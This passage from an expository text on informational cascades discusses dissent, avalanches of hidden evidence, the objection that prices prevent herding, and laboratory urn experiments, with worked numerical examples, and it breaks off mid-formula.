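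If Bob has the slightly better signal, he acts on his own results instead of tossing a coin, so the chance of a correct cascade rises to 81 percent, as it did when he merely overrated them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, and that US Navy courts follow a similar order today. Voting in this order helps, but cascades still form quickly unless later speakers know more than all the earlier ones combined.

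An expert can do even more good by arriving late. If a specialist with a precision of 0.8 chooses first, everyone copies her and is right 80 percent of the time. If she instead arrives after Ann, Bob and a thousand copyists have adopted the treatment, the odds in its favor are 3.05 to 1. A discouraging signal divides them by 4, to 0.76 to 1, so she rejects the treatment and the next doctor's own signal matters again. Doctors who come long after her are right 87 percent of the time. A specialist needs a precision above 0.75 to break this cascade. With a precision of 0.71, a discouraging signal would leave her odds at 1.25 to 1, and she would adopt the treatment like everyone else.

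### The overturning principle

If a rational person visibly departs from a herd, her departure should shift public belief enough to end the herd, however long it has lasted. Smith and Sørensen (2018), in *Observational Learning*, call this the overturning principle. The specialist saw the same thousand adoptions as the next doctor and also had her own signal. If she concluded that rejecting was better, a doctor who has only the public record should reject too.

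Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, give a short proof that after she rejects, the public belief that the treatment is better must be below 50 percent. The public belief is then the average of all the beliefs that could have led her to reject, and each of those is below 50 percent.

An example from Smith and Sørensen shows how large the shift can be. In it, a private signal on its own could leave a person at any probability between 0 and 100 percent that the herd is right, all equally likely. Suppose the public odds are 100 to 1 that the herd is right. The next person will depart from it about once in 10,000 times if it is right, and about twice in 100 times if it is wrong. A departure is therefore about 200 times as likely if the herd is wrong, so it moves the odds from 100 to 1 in the herd's favour to about 2 to 1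 against it. If the odds started at a million to one, a departure would be far rarer, but it would still move them to about 2 to 1 against.

The principle is narrower than it may seem. A doctor whose own signal is encouraging can still reasonably adopt the treatment after the specialist rejects it, since she would put the odds at 1.78 to 1 in its favor. Public belief also only has to cross the threshold at which the dissenter would act. That threshold is 50 percent for someone choosing between two treatments, but a scientist might warn of a danger as soon as she thinks it 10 percent likely. After her warning, others have to raise their estimate to at least 10 percent, not 50.

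### What the principle takes for granted

Smith and Sørensen themselves ask whether one deviator from a herd of a million could change what everyone else does. The principle that a single dissenter can overturn a herd holds only if observers are sure that she reasoned correctly from her evidence and wanted what they want.

Even a small chance of error makes a dissenter's choice much weaker evidence against the herd. In the example with odds of 100 to 1, suppose that 2 percent of people choose at random, so that one person in a hundred departs from the herd for no reason. A departure is then only 2.9 times as likely if the herd is wrong as if it is right, and it lowers the odds to 34 to 1. At a million to one, it would hardly change the odds, because observers would attribute it to error. A departure that should overturn a herd of perfect reasoners should therefore barely affect one whose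 members sometimes make mistakes. To tell which case applies, an outsider has to look at the dissenter's reasons as well as her choice.

A departure can be just as hard to interpret when people have different aims. Smith and Sørensen imagine Texas drivers who don't know which of two roads leads to Houston and which to Dallas. Seventy percent want to go to Houston and the rest to Dallas. A driver who leaves the main stream of traffic may know something about the roads, or she may be going to Dallas. The traffic can even settle into a split that would be the same whichever road led to Houston. The split then contains no information about the roads, so each driver has to rely on her own signal.

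*Moral Inversion* explains that rewards for endorsing an account weaken each endorsement as evidence and, if observers know about the rewards, strengthen each statement against the account. Suppose that two accounts start at even odds and that signals come in every strength, as before. With no reward, an endorsement of either account has a likelihood ratio of 3 in that account's favour. If endorsing one of them brings a bonus worth a fifth as much as being right, the ratio for endorsing that account falls to 2.3 and the ratio for endorsing the other rises to 4. If a speaker loses her job for giving a warning, her warning therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who makes a living by giving it.

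### Overconfident and deliberate dissenters

Some people dissent because they think too highly of their own evidence. Suppose Eve's signal has a precision of 0.7, like most doctors', but she always follows it and rejects the treatment after a thousand adoptions. If her colleagues know this about her, they give her rejection the same weight as the discouraging study in the earlier example. If they mistake her for a specialist who has weighed the herd's evidence properly, they infer that her signal outweighed that evidence and turn against the treatment, although it still has a 57 percent chance of being better.

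Overconfidence can still help the group, as it did when Bob overrated his own patients' results. Arieli and colleagues report that Bernardo and Welch concluded, mostly from numerical analysis, that moderate overconfidence is good for society.

Arieli and colleagues find a similar benefit when people underrate each other's evidence. In their model, strong evidence is possible but rare. The chance that a signal puts an option's probability below a small number q is proportional to q raised to a power α, so strong evidence is rarer when α is higher. People know the strength of their own signals but may misjudge α for everyone else. If they overestimate it by less than 1, the expected number of people who choose wrongly is finite. If they judged each other accurately, that number would be infinite in the example where all probabilities are equally likely, which makes α equal to 1. If they overestimate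 α by 1 or more, they follow their own signals so often that no herd lasts. If they underestimate it, a wrong herd can last forever.

A person who reasons perfectly might also dissent on purpose to help those who decide after her. Suppose Carol, who would normally copy Ann and Bob, follows her own signal instead, and the other doctors know it. Her chance of choosing correctly drops from 75 to 70 percent. But doctors who come long after her are right 83 percent of the time instead of 75, which benefits many patients.

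*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) works out what people should do if they care about everyone who comes later, though less about those further in the future. Herds should still form, but less readily. An earlier version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 2005), shows that, for many common kinds of signal, people should lean harder against an action as it becomes more popular. Wrong herds remain possible even among very patient people, because a choice among a few actions conveys limited information.

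None of this makes a contrarian more likely to be right. If everyone knows why Carol rejected, her rejection counts as exactly one discouraging signal. Someone who disagrees with the majority as a matter of policy helps the group by adding a signal, but her disagreement is weaker evidence than that of someone who dissents reluctantly.

### Putting a number on a statement

An outsider can allow for these possibilities by estimating a likelihood ratio for the statement. She divides the probability that this person would have said this by now if the claim were true by the probability that they would have said it by now if the claim were false. Errors, rewards and a taste for controversy make the statement more likely even if the claim is false, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

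Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. A habitual alarmist warns that it is. He had a 0.9 chance of giving this warning if the technology were dangerous and a 0.8 chance if it were safe, so the warning multiplies her odds by 1.125 and her belief rises to 5.6 percent. Now suppose that she instead learns that a long-time optimist has changed sides. If the optimist had a 0.3 chance of doing so if the technology were dangerous and a 0.05 chance if it were safe, the news multiplies her odds by 6 and her belief rises from 5 percent to 24 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how much the weight of a warning depends on who gives it.

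| What the outsider learns | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist warns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| Alarmist says it is safe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Optimist warns | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 24% |
| Optimist stays optimistic | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 3.7% |

The optimist's warning changes the outsider's belief a lot without reversing it, because there was a 0.05 chance that she would convert even if the technology were safe, whether by mistake or from another motive. That estimate needs the most care. If the chance were 0.15, perhaps because she had just left a company that sells the technology, the ratio would be 2 and the outsider's belief would rise only to 9.5 percent.

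When another optimist converts, the outsider has to estimate the probabilities again, taking the first conversion into account. Suppose the new convert relied mostly on the first one's judgement and would have followed her with a probability of 0.6 if the technology were dangerous and 0.5 if it were safe. The ratio is then 1.2, and the outsider's belief rises from 24 to 27 percent. If the new convert had reached the same conclusion independently, with the original ratio of 6, it would rise to 65 percent. Finding out whether the two had talked, and whether the later convert can give reasons that the earlier one did not, is therefore worthwhile.

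Converts are also more likely to make news than people who keep their opinions. Suppose four other optimists, equally well informed and working independently, considered the question and kept their views. Each of them has a ratio of 0.74, so the outsider's belief should rise to only 8.5 percent, instead of the 24 percent that the convert alone would justify. With twenty such optimists, the chance that at least one would convert is 64 percent even if the technology is safe. So if she hears that some prominent optimist has changed sides, but not how many optimists there were or what the others did, her belief should rise only from 5 to 7.6 percent.

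### Status and precision

How much a speaker's opinion is worth as evidence depends on her precision, even though her status determines how many people hear and copy her. Fame may be a sign of precision if she earned it by being right about similar questions, but it is a poor one outside her field. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whose choice of athletic shoes is an expert endorsement but whose endorsement of an unrelated product may be less compelling.

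A famous convert can start a cascade even if she knows little more than anyone else, so her status is useful for predicting whether opinion will swing. To judge what is true, readers should instead consider her record on comparable questions, whether she examined the evidence herself, and whether she has seen anything that others have not.

High status may also keep other people's evidence out of view. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the premature deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected who published in their subfields. Premature deaths are useful to study because their timing probably has little to do with how promising the field's ideas are.

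After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published far fewer articles in the field. Other scientists published 8.6 percent more on average, according to Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. These additional articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and their authors were more likely to be new to the field. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

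One would expect this if a fashion leader's judgement had kept others from acting on their own ideas. But the outsiders may not have stayed away because they believed the star was right. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all made entry harder, so some outsiders may have doubted the star all along and expected a hostile reception. The study also measured articles, not beliefs, and an average rise of 8.6 percent is much smaller than the reversal of a whole field's opinion. The study is better evidence that prominent scientists can discourage competing work than that one prominent convert can change what a field believes.

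## Checking for private doubts that a small event could release

The outsiders who stayed out of a star scientist's field may have had their own evidence. When many people hold evidence back because they would lose something by acting on it, a small event can release it all at once, in an informational avalanche. The new opinion can rest on much more evidence than one that forms when a cascade collapses, although the two look similar from a distance, since in both cases opinion turns quickly after news that seems too slight to justify the change.

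### How a trading fee hides information

Lee modelled a market for one security, whose value is either high or low. A new trader arrives in each round with a private signal. Traders may buy or sell any quantity at any time, but each pays a fixed fee for her first trade. A market maker, a dealer who quotes one price and trades with everyone at it, sets that price to the security's expected value given all earlier trades.

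In a simplified version, the security is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, each trader's signal is correct 70% of the time, each trader can buy or sell one unit, and the fee is $10. The price starts at $50. The first trader has an encouraging signal, so she values the security at $70 and buys it for an expected gain of $20 before the fee. The market maker infers her signal and raises the price to $70. The second trader also has an encouraging signal and buys, which raises the price to $84.50.

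A third trader with an encouraging signal would value the security at $92.70. Buying would gain her only $8.20, which is less than the fee, so she does nothing. She would have sold if her signal had been discouraging, so the market maker can tell from her inaction that it was encouraging, and he raises the price to $92.70. After that, a discouraging signal lowers a trader's estimate to $84.50, so selling would also gain her less than the fee. Later traders therefore stay out whichever signal they have, and nobody else learns what their signals were.

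Suppose ten traders have stayed out when another arrives with a discouraging signal of unusually high precision, 0.9. She values the security at $58.50 and sells. The market maker knows that only someone with such a signal would sell, so he cuts the price to $58.50. At that price the fee no longer deters the other ten. Those with discouraging signals expect to gain about $21 by selling, and those with encouraging ones about $18 by buying, so they all trade in the same round. If the security is worthless, seven of the ten signals will on average be discouraging, and the price ends at about $4.50.

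Lee divides such an episode into four phases:

| Phase | What traders do | Price if the security is worthless | Price if it is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | the first few buy | rises from $50 to $92.70 | rises from $50 to $92.70 |
| Euphoria | ten more arrive and stay out | $92.70 | $92.70 |
| Trigger | one well-informed trader sells | $58.50 | $58.50 |
| Panic | the ten trade at once | $4.50 | $97.70 |

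The terms "euphoria" and "panic" suggest more emotion than the model contains. Euphoria is the cascade, during which nothing happens, and panic is the avalanche, during which everyone calculates correctly. The price can even end up higher after the panic than it was before the trigger, because the ten hidden signals usually favour the truth, whether that supports a higher or a lower price.

In Lee's full model, traders' signals differ in strength, and those with weaker signals stop trading first. In a profession, the equivalent would be for people with mild doubts to fall silent while a few with striking evidence keep speaking.

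In a review of this literature, *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, Romano (2009) objects that Lee's market maker cannot change the price within a round, however many orders come in. If he could, three more sales would take the price in the simplified version from $58.50 to $10. The next seller would gain only $5.50, so the rush of selling would be much smaller. This problem seems less serious for a model of expert opinion, because experts probably find it easier to voice a doubt after others have done so, whereas traders get a worse price after others have sold.

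### What an avalanche is worth as evidence

When the doctors' cascade reversed in the earlier example, the new consensus was based on one study and two doctors' rejections, and it had an 81 percent chance of being right. Ten doctors who reveal their signals provide far more evidence. At a precision of 0.7, seven of the ten signals point to the truth on average and three point away from it. The net four signals give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the truth. If the treatment is worse, combining these odds with the 3 to 1 in its favour from Ann's and Bob's choices gives odds of about 10 to 1 against it, or a 91 percent chance that it is worse. With twenty doctors, the odds against it would be almost 290 to 1.

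These figures are averages. A set of ten signals will split evenly about one time in ten and favour the wrong answer about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that doctors with encouraging results report them too. If only the seven with discouraging results come forward, an outsider who forgets to ask about the other three will think the new evidence favours the seven doctors' view by almost 380 to 1 instead of 30 to 1.

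The strength of the triggering news is a poor guide to how much evidence it releases. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) model a bubble that survives because the rational traders who could burst it cannot coordinate when to sell. News can have an effect out of proportion to its content by letting them sell at the same time. A resignation or an open letter could similarly let experts speak up together if each has been waiting for a good moment.

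A sudden fall doesn't prove that anyone was withholding information. *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* (2005) gives nearly the opposite explanation. Economic activity generates public information, and there is more of it in good times, so everybody finds out quickly when conditions worsen. In bad times there is less to observe, so people are slow to notice when conditions improve, which makes the recovery slow.

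### Waiting for someone else to move

Hidden information can also come out without any outside news. In *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, Caplin and Leahy (1994) describe a market in which people follow a routine that keeps what they know private. They keep learning until some of them know enough to depart from the routine. Their departure reveals some of what they know, and the others react. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to investment in an industry and outline how it could apply to bank runs and political upheavals. If they are right, a long calm is weak evidence that all is well, because it would look the same while bad news was building up.

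People may also hold back because they hope to learn from whoever goes first. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) consider firms that can invest now or wait. No firm's profit depends on what the others do, but each investment reveals that a firm has found an opportunity, which suggests that conditions are good. If every firm with an opportunity invested at once, any one of them might do better to wait a round and learn from the rest, but if they all waited, none would learn anything. Each firm therefore invests with whatever probability makes investing and waiting equally attractive.

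Suppose each of a great many firms has a 70 percent chance of finding an investment opportunity if conditions are good and a 30 percent chance if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely at the start. An investment costs $60 and returns $100 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, and waiting a round reduces the value of any gain by a tenth. A firm with an opportunity would gain $10 on average by investing immediately. Yet even in good conditions, there is a 39 percent chance that nobody invests in the first round. If that happens, every firm becomes too pessimistic to ever invest, even though most had found an opportunity that would have been profitable. More firms would not help, since Chamley and Gale show that adding firms only increases the number that delay.

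If enough firms invest, the others learn the truth and rush in. Chamley and Gale find that, when there are many patient firms, a mistaken rush is very unlikely but a mistaken collapse is not. In their model, a rush into costly action is therefore good evidence of good conditions, while inaction is weak evidence of bad ones. In the example, a first round without investment is 0.58 times as likely under good conditions as under bad ones.

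Murto and Välimäki (2010), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, study when people leave. Their model fits experts better in one respect, because people in it keep receiving private evidence. For example, firms might enter a new market without knowing whether their own products are good. A firm with a good product eventually has an unmistakable success, while a firm with a bad one never does. If a firm starts with even odds that its product is good, and a good product would have a 10 percent chance of success each month, a year without success lowers the probability that the product is good to 22 percent. Firms see who leaves the market but not each other's results.

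Exits are rare most of the time. A firm that has had no success grows more pessimistic, but it is somewhat reassured that the others are staying. When one firm leaves, the other firms without success infer that it had none either, and leaving suddenly looks attractive to them too. But if they were all about to leave, each would prefer to wait a moment and see how many of the others left. So some leave and some wait, and each further exit keeps the wave going. The wave ends when a round passes without an exit, which restores some optimism, or when every firm that has had no success is gone.

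The size of a wave depends partly on chance, even with a very large number of firms, so the number that leave together is a poor measure of how bad the news was. Watching others also makes firms stay longer, and when the market is bad for most of them, they find out too late. In an earlier paper, *Learning in a Model of Exit*, Murto and Välimäki concluded that almost everyone in a large group eventually does the right thing, but at a much higher cost than if they had shared what they knew.

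### The objection that prices prevent herding

Without the fee, the simplified market would never have frozen. At any price, a trader with an encouraging signal thinks the security is worth more and buys, and a trader with a discouraging one thinks it is worth less and sells, so every trade reveals a signal. Romano attributes this objection to Avery and Zemsky, who proved in 1998 that no cascade forms when prices adjust to all the available information. The doctors could get caught in a cascade because a treatment's popularity didn't make it less attractive, whereas popularity in a market raises the price until a doubter gains by selling.

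Lee himself raised a similar objection in 1993. Investors who can invest any amount reveal their signals by how much they choose, just as the doctors would by announcing exact probabilities.

A fixed trading cost is one answer to both objections. In Lee's model, traders can choose any quantity and the price moves between rounds, but trading still stops once a signal is worth less than the fee. Cipriani and Guarino offer another answer in *Herd behavior and contagion in financial markets*, where traders can value the same security differently. When the price already reflects near certainty about the security's value, a new signal changes a trader's estimate by less than her personal reasons for buying or selling do, so her trade no longer reveals the signal. They also find that a cascade in one market can start one in another and keep prices wrong for a long time.

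Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that the objection depends on there being only two possible values. In their example, a bank whose competitor has just failed may fail too, be unaffected, or thrive by taking over the competitor's customers. Suppose these outcomes are equally likely and would make the bank's shares worth $0, $50 and $100 respectively, so the price is $50. An investor receives a private signal that has probability 0.6 if the bank will fail, 0.2 if it will be unaffected and 0.5 if it will thrive. She values the shares at $46 and sells. If good news then rules out failure, the price rises to $75, but her estimate rises to $86, so she buys. She has switched from selling to buying, following the crowd, even though the price already reflects all the public news.

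In the model, a long run of purchases by other traders has much the same effect as the good news. Park and Sabourian call this switching "herding" and find that prices swing more than they would if traders could not learn from each other. But as Romano explains, herding is not necessarily a cascade, because traders with the strongest signals still act on them and others keep learning.

Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, accept both objections when people act in a fixed order. But when people choose when to act, they eventually lose more by waiting for information than they gain from it, so they invest on relatively little of it. Chari and Kehoe also consider what happens if people can tell each other their signals. In a fixed order, people would have no reason to lie, and no herd need form. But if those who invest early earn more, herds can form even when everyone can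 talk. Researchers racing to publish first may be in a similar position.

Most of the experimental evidence that Romano reviews supports the objection. In Cipriani and Guarino's laboratory market, cascades formed when the price was fixed but not when it could move, though participants often ignored their signals by not trading or by trading against the market. When the experimenters charged a fee, participants tended to form cascades of not trading, as the theory predicts, but the price was not significantly less informative.

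Data from real trades give the objection less support. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino used 1995 trading data for Ashland Inc. and found that herding occurred often. On days when some traders had private information, an average of 2 percent of those traders followed the crowd in buying and 4 percent in selling. On some days the proportion was above 10 percent. The resulting pricing errors averaged 4 percent of the share's expected value, which Cipriani and Guarino consider an important inefficiency.

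Trading costs do not always hide information, however. In *Financial transaction taxes and the informational efficiency of financial markets*, Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2022) estimated how a tax on trades would affect 60 New York stocks. They found that the tax would make prices more informative overall, because informed traders would account for more of the trading. For some less liquid stocks, though, it would block private information, as the fee does in Lee's model. Similarly, a cost of speaking could silence people with nothing to add as well as people with mild doubts.

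The objection applies only weakly to most professions, because they have no price that makes doubting a popular view more rewarding. It applies more strongly where experts bet on their opinions or regularly publish exact probabilities.

### Signs of hidden information

An outsider can begin by asking what a member of the profession would risk by voicing a mild doubt. Few doubts are likely to be hidden if the risk is an awkward conversation, but many could be if it is the loss of a grant or a job. Lee's fee is the same for buyers and sellers, so the signals it hides may support the consensus or contradict it. When a profession punishes only dissent, supporters speak freely, so the views that stay hidden are mostly contrary.

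Dissent may also be riskier for some members than for others. Romano describes a model by Dasgupta and Prat in which fund managers care about their reputations as well as their profits. As the market becomes more certain, dissenting becomes less profitable, and the managers conform. In a later version, traders who care only about profit go against the crowd. Retired experts, or those whose income doesn't depend on their colleagues' approval, might provide a similar comparison.

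Anonymous surveys are a more direct check, but their wording matters. In the frozen market, all ten waiting traders think the security is probably worth $100, so a secret yes-or-no vote would be unanimous. Suppose the security is actually worthless and the traders are asked how likely it is to be worth $100. On average, seven would say 84 percent and three would say 97 percent. Their average of 88 percent is only a little below the public figure of 93 percent, yet combining their ten signals with the public evidence would give a probability of 30 percent. Because a small gap between private and public confidence can hide a lot of contrary evidence, it is better to ask people what they have seen for themselves than what they believe overall. If many people privately reject what they say in public, preference falsification is a more likely explanation than a cascade.

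People's decisions about their own money or families can also reveal their doubts. A doctor might prescribe a drug to her patients but advise her parents against it, or an executive might predict success while selling his shares. Either could have an innocent reason, such as a parent's allergy or a house purchase, so this kind of hedging is informative mainly when many people with little else in common do it.

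Once opinion has started to move, the reasons people give can help show whether they already had doubts. Data that took months to collect cannot be a reaction to last week's news. If many experts publish case notes or failed experiments within days of the trigger, and this material predates the trigger and comes from separate work, they had probably been holding it back. People who join a new cascade are more likely to cite the same event or the same famous convert. A long list of arguments is weaker evidence of earlier doubt than old data is, because an intelligent person can think of reasons for a new opinion in an afternoon.

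## What experiments show about fragility

In the simple binary model, modest contrary evidence can break a cascade no matter how long it has lasted. This prediction assumes that people reason without error and know that everyone else does too. Economists have tested the prediction in the laboratory, where they know each participant's private signal and can tell when someone ignores it.

### The urn experiment

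Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with a guessing game. They picked one of two urns at random, and six participants took turns privately drawing a ball and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn, and participants earned money for guessing correctly. When the first guesses agreed, later participants had good reason to repeat them whatever they drew, and cascades formed in most of these rounds.

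Goeree and colleagues report that participants whose ball contradicted the cascade followed the ball more than a quarter of the time. Still, 64 percent of the 45 sequences contained a cascade that nobody broke. Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment with groups of ten in *Information Cascades*, and the figure was 62 percent. Such short sequences leave few turns in which to see what happens after a break.

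### Longer sequences

Goeree and colleagues therefore ran the game with 20 or 40 people. The balls were right five times in nine in some sessions and six times in nine in others. In theory, almost every sequence should have entered a cascade within the first few guesses and stayed in it. Only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 guesses did so, and only 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. The groups of 40 show how quickly unbroken cascades disappeared:

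| Guesses so far | Unbroken cascade, precision 5/9 | Unbroken cascade, precision 6/9 | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 53% | 98–99% |
| 10 | 14% | 42% | 100% |
| 20 | 2% | 32% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 13% | 100% |

Most sequences went through several cascades. The average number per sequence ranged from about three in the steadiest sessions to more than seven in the least steady. The average cascade lasted between two and eight guesses, depending on the session.

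Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so a break usually reflected contrary evidence. Partly for this reason, later cascades tended to be more accurate. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right about 21 percent of the time, whereas after a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6 percent of the time.

That still means almost four in five broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong answer. Some of this is to be expected, because under the counting rule that Goeree and colleagues use, a break cancels one of the two guesses that started the cascade, so the old answer is still one ahead. The next guess can restore the cascade, but a reversal takes at least three more guesses the other way. But at a precision of 6/9, 53 percent of broken wrong cascades would have reversed if everyone had followed their own ball after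 a break until one answer led by two again. In the experiments, 31 percent reversed in groups of 20 and 20 percent in groups of 40.

The gap arose partly because many people went back to following the crowd. Of those who drew a contrary ball immediately after a break, 32 to 67 percent followed the ball across the four kinds of session. Some sequences may also have ended before a reversal was complete.

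### Why people break cascades

Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when they would lose more by it, and they know that others do the same.

People lose less accuracy by breaking a cascade when their signals are less precise. Suppose a third person's ball contradicts two earlier guesses that each followed a ball, which leaves one ball's worth of evidence for the crowd's answer. At a precision of 5/9, following her own ball instead of the crowd lowers her chance of being right from 56 to 44 percent. At 3/4, it falls from 75 to 25 percent. In one extra session with a precision of 3/4, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 guesses held an unbroken cascade. Cascades therefore seem to be least stable where each person's own evidence is weakest.

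Because people make errors of this kind, their choices during a cascade still reveal some information about their private signals. In the doctors' example, Carol sees odds of 3.05 to 1 in favour of the treatment. If she made errors at the rate that Goeree and colleagues estimated from all their sessions, she would reject it about 31 percent of the time after a discouraging signal but only 1 percent of the time after an encouraging one. If she adopts, Dan should therefore raise the odds to about 3.5 to 1, whereas in the simple binary model he would learn nothing from her choice. If she rejects, he should lower them to about 1.4 to 1. Over a very long sequence, these small changes would lead the group to the truth. They also make a longer cascade somewhat harder to break, and Goeree and colleagues found that the chance of a collapse fell as a cascade went on.

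Random error explains only part of how participants chose. When the evidence was evenly balanced, 85 percent followed their own ball, although either choice was equally likely to be right. The model fitted much better when Goeree and colleagues assumed that people treat their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls.

### How much people overrate their own evidence

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, estimated which choice would have paid best in each situation across 13 experiments, given how earlier participants had actually behaved. The average person contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although doing so would have paid better at any odds above 1 to 1. When following others paid best, most people did not do it.

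In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object to how Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs. Participants had been told how reliable the signals were, but his estimates relied on how often the signals happened to be right. Chance patterns in the draws could therefore make a choice look better or worse in ways no participant could have known. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied his method to simulated players who understood the odds correctly and made only quantal response errors. These players also appeared reluctant to follow others.

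They then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of which were also in Weizsäcker's data. In this analysis, people switched when the probability that their signal was wrong reached 61 percent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was best, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 percent of the time. The bias therefore exists, but it is smaller than Weizsäcker had estimated.

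Generosity may partly explain why people follow their own signals rather than the crowd. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) had two groups play side by side and showed later participants only one group's guesses. People whose guesses would be shown followed their own signals more often, which helped those who came later. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), when contradicting one's own signal was only slightly the better choice, 73 percent of people whose guesses stayed private went against their signal, compared with 45 percent of those whose guesses others might see.

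Goeree and colleagues had rejected this explanation because people near the end of a sequence, who had few successors to help, overrated their own signals just as much as earlier people did. Comparing public and private guesses seems a more direct test. If the explanation is right, experts who expect colleagues to learn from them may reveal more of their own evidence than the simple binary model allows.

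### Why better evidence often failed to break a cascade

The evidence so far suggests that cascades are even more fragile than theory predicts. But in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) found them less fragile than theory predicts when people with better signals joined. Nine participants guessed in turn, using signals right two times in three. Seven others watched them and made their own guesses, using signals right four times in five.

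A stronger signal has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as two ordinary signals combined. A cascade in this game never holds more evidence than that, and the experimenters set the starting odds so that a tie would favor the participant's own signal. Participants with the stronger signal should therefore always have followed it. In two experiments, they did so in only 35 and 31 percent of the cases where it contradicted a cascade. They broke the cascade at least half the time when the majority led by two or three guesses, but less than one time in six when it led by four or more.

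In one of the experiments, participants also earned money for accurately stating how likely each urn was. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs 97 percent of the time, so they believed the crowd rather than hiding their real opinions to fit in. Their confidence in the crowd's choice should have stopped rising once a cascade began, but it kept rising with each further guess, almost as if everyone had been following their own signal. If they had been, a lead of two guesses would match one better signal, a lead of three would outweigh it, and a lead of four would be worth four times as much as that signal.

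The assumption is partly reasonable, since some participants do go against a cascade, but people overestimate how much evidence each person who joins it adds. Koessler and colleagues fitted a model in which participants can misjudge how carefully others choose and what others think of third people. The results suggest that participants follow other people's reasoning for only a few steps. They know the person before them had a signal, but they do not fully work out how often that person was copying someone who was copying someone else.

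These findings conflict less with the results from the long sequences than they seem to. Most of the cascades that Goeree and colleagues saw collapse were short, and their participants had weak signals and therefore gave up little in expected earnings by breaking a cascade. Koessler and colleagues also saw short cascades break often. In both experiments, cascades became harder to break as they grew.

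In 2018, March and Ziegelmeyer estimated how much information each run of guesses held, given how people had actually made them. Even long majorities held only about as much information as two ordinary signals. Some participants received stronger signals, which were right 18 times in 21 (a likelihood ratio of 6), and should always have trusted them. But when at least four more guesses went against their signal than with it, about half of these participants followed the crowd, even though their own signal was at least one and a half times as likely to be right as the majority.

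The participants would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses. They made the best choice 98 percent of the time in the first round, before there were any guesses to see, and 92 percent of the time in later rounds.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to separate the possible causes. In one, participants saw other people's signals directly, so they had nothing to infer. Some still gave the crowd too much weight, so they were combining the evidence badly. In another, participants saw guesses by computers that they knew followed the rational strategy. Once such computers are in a cascade, their guesses contain no information, yet excessive herding was even more pronounced. March and Ziegelmeyer suggest that people who see a guess of "blue" think of a blue ball and forget how often a player with an orange ball would have guessed the same. When the guesses came from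 other people, participants herded somewhat less because they were uncertain how those people chose.

Individuals differed widely from the averages. In the first of the 2018 experiments, about a third of the participants who guessed in private learned well from others, a third conformed too much and a third relied too much on their own signals. A real profession probably has both conformists, who keep a cascade going, and stubborn members who could break it.

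Seeing what others do can also help people. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues compared groups that had the same public data. People who could also see others' past actions chose the best action more often, although those actions added no relevant information. Copying presumably helped people who had misread the data themselves. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (2026), Agranov, Gillen and Persitz ran experiments on networks and found that people imitated better-informed neighbours too little. The mistake that March and Ziegelmeyer identified is therefore a failure to notice when many choices rest on the same few signals, which is narrower than a general tendency to imitate too readily.

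### When refusals are invisible

In all the urn games above, people saw every earlier choice. Outside the laboratory, they often see only those who acted. A doctor may know how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and decided against it. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024), in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, tested such a situation with groups of 3, 10 and 19. Each participant received a signal about whether a project was good, which was right 70% of the time, and saw how many people had already invested. Participants did not know their place in the order, so they could not tell how many had declined.

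In theory, a person who sees no investors should still follow her own signal. If everybody in her position refused whatever their signal, nobody would ever invest. She would then learn nothing from seeing no investors, and would do better to invest if her own signal was good, so a cascade of refusal cannot occur. A cascade of investment should begin once 2 people in a group of 3, 4 in a group of 10, or 7 in a group of 19 have invested.

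The absence of investors is still bad news, because it is more likely if the project is bad. Averaged over all the places a person might have in a group of n, it leaves someone with a good signal at odds of

(1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

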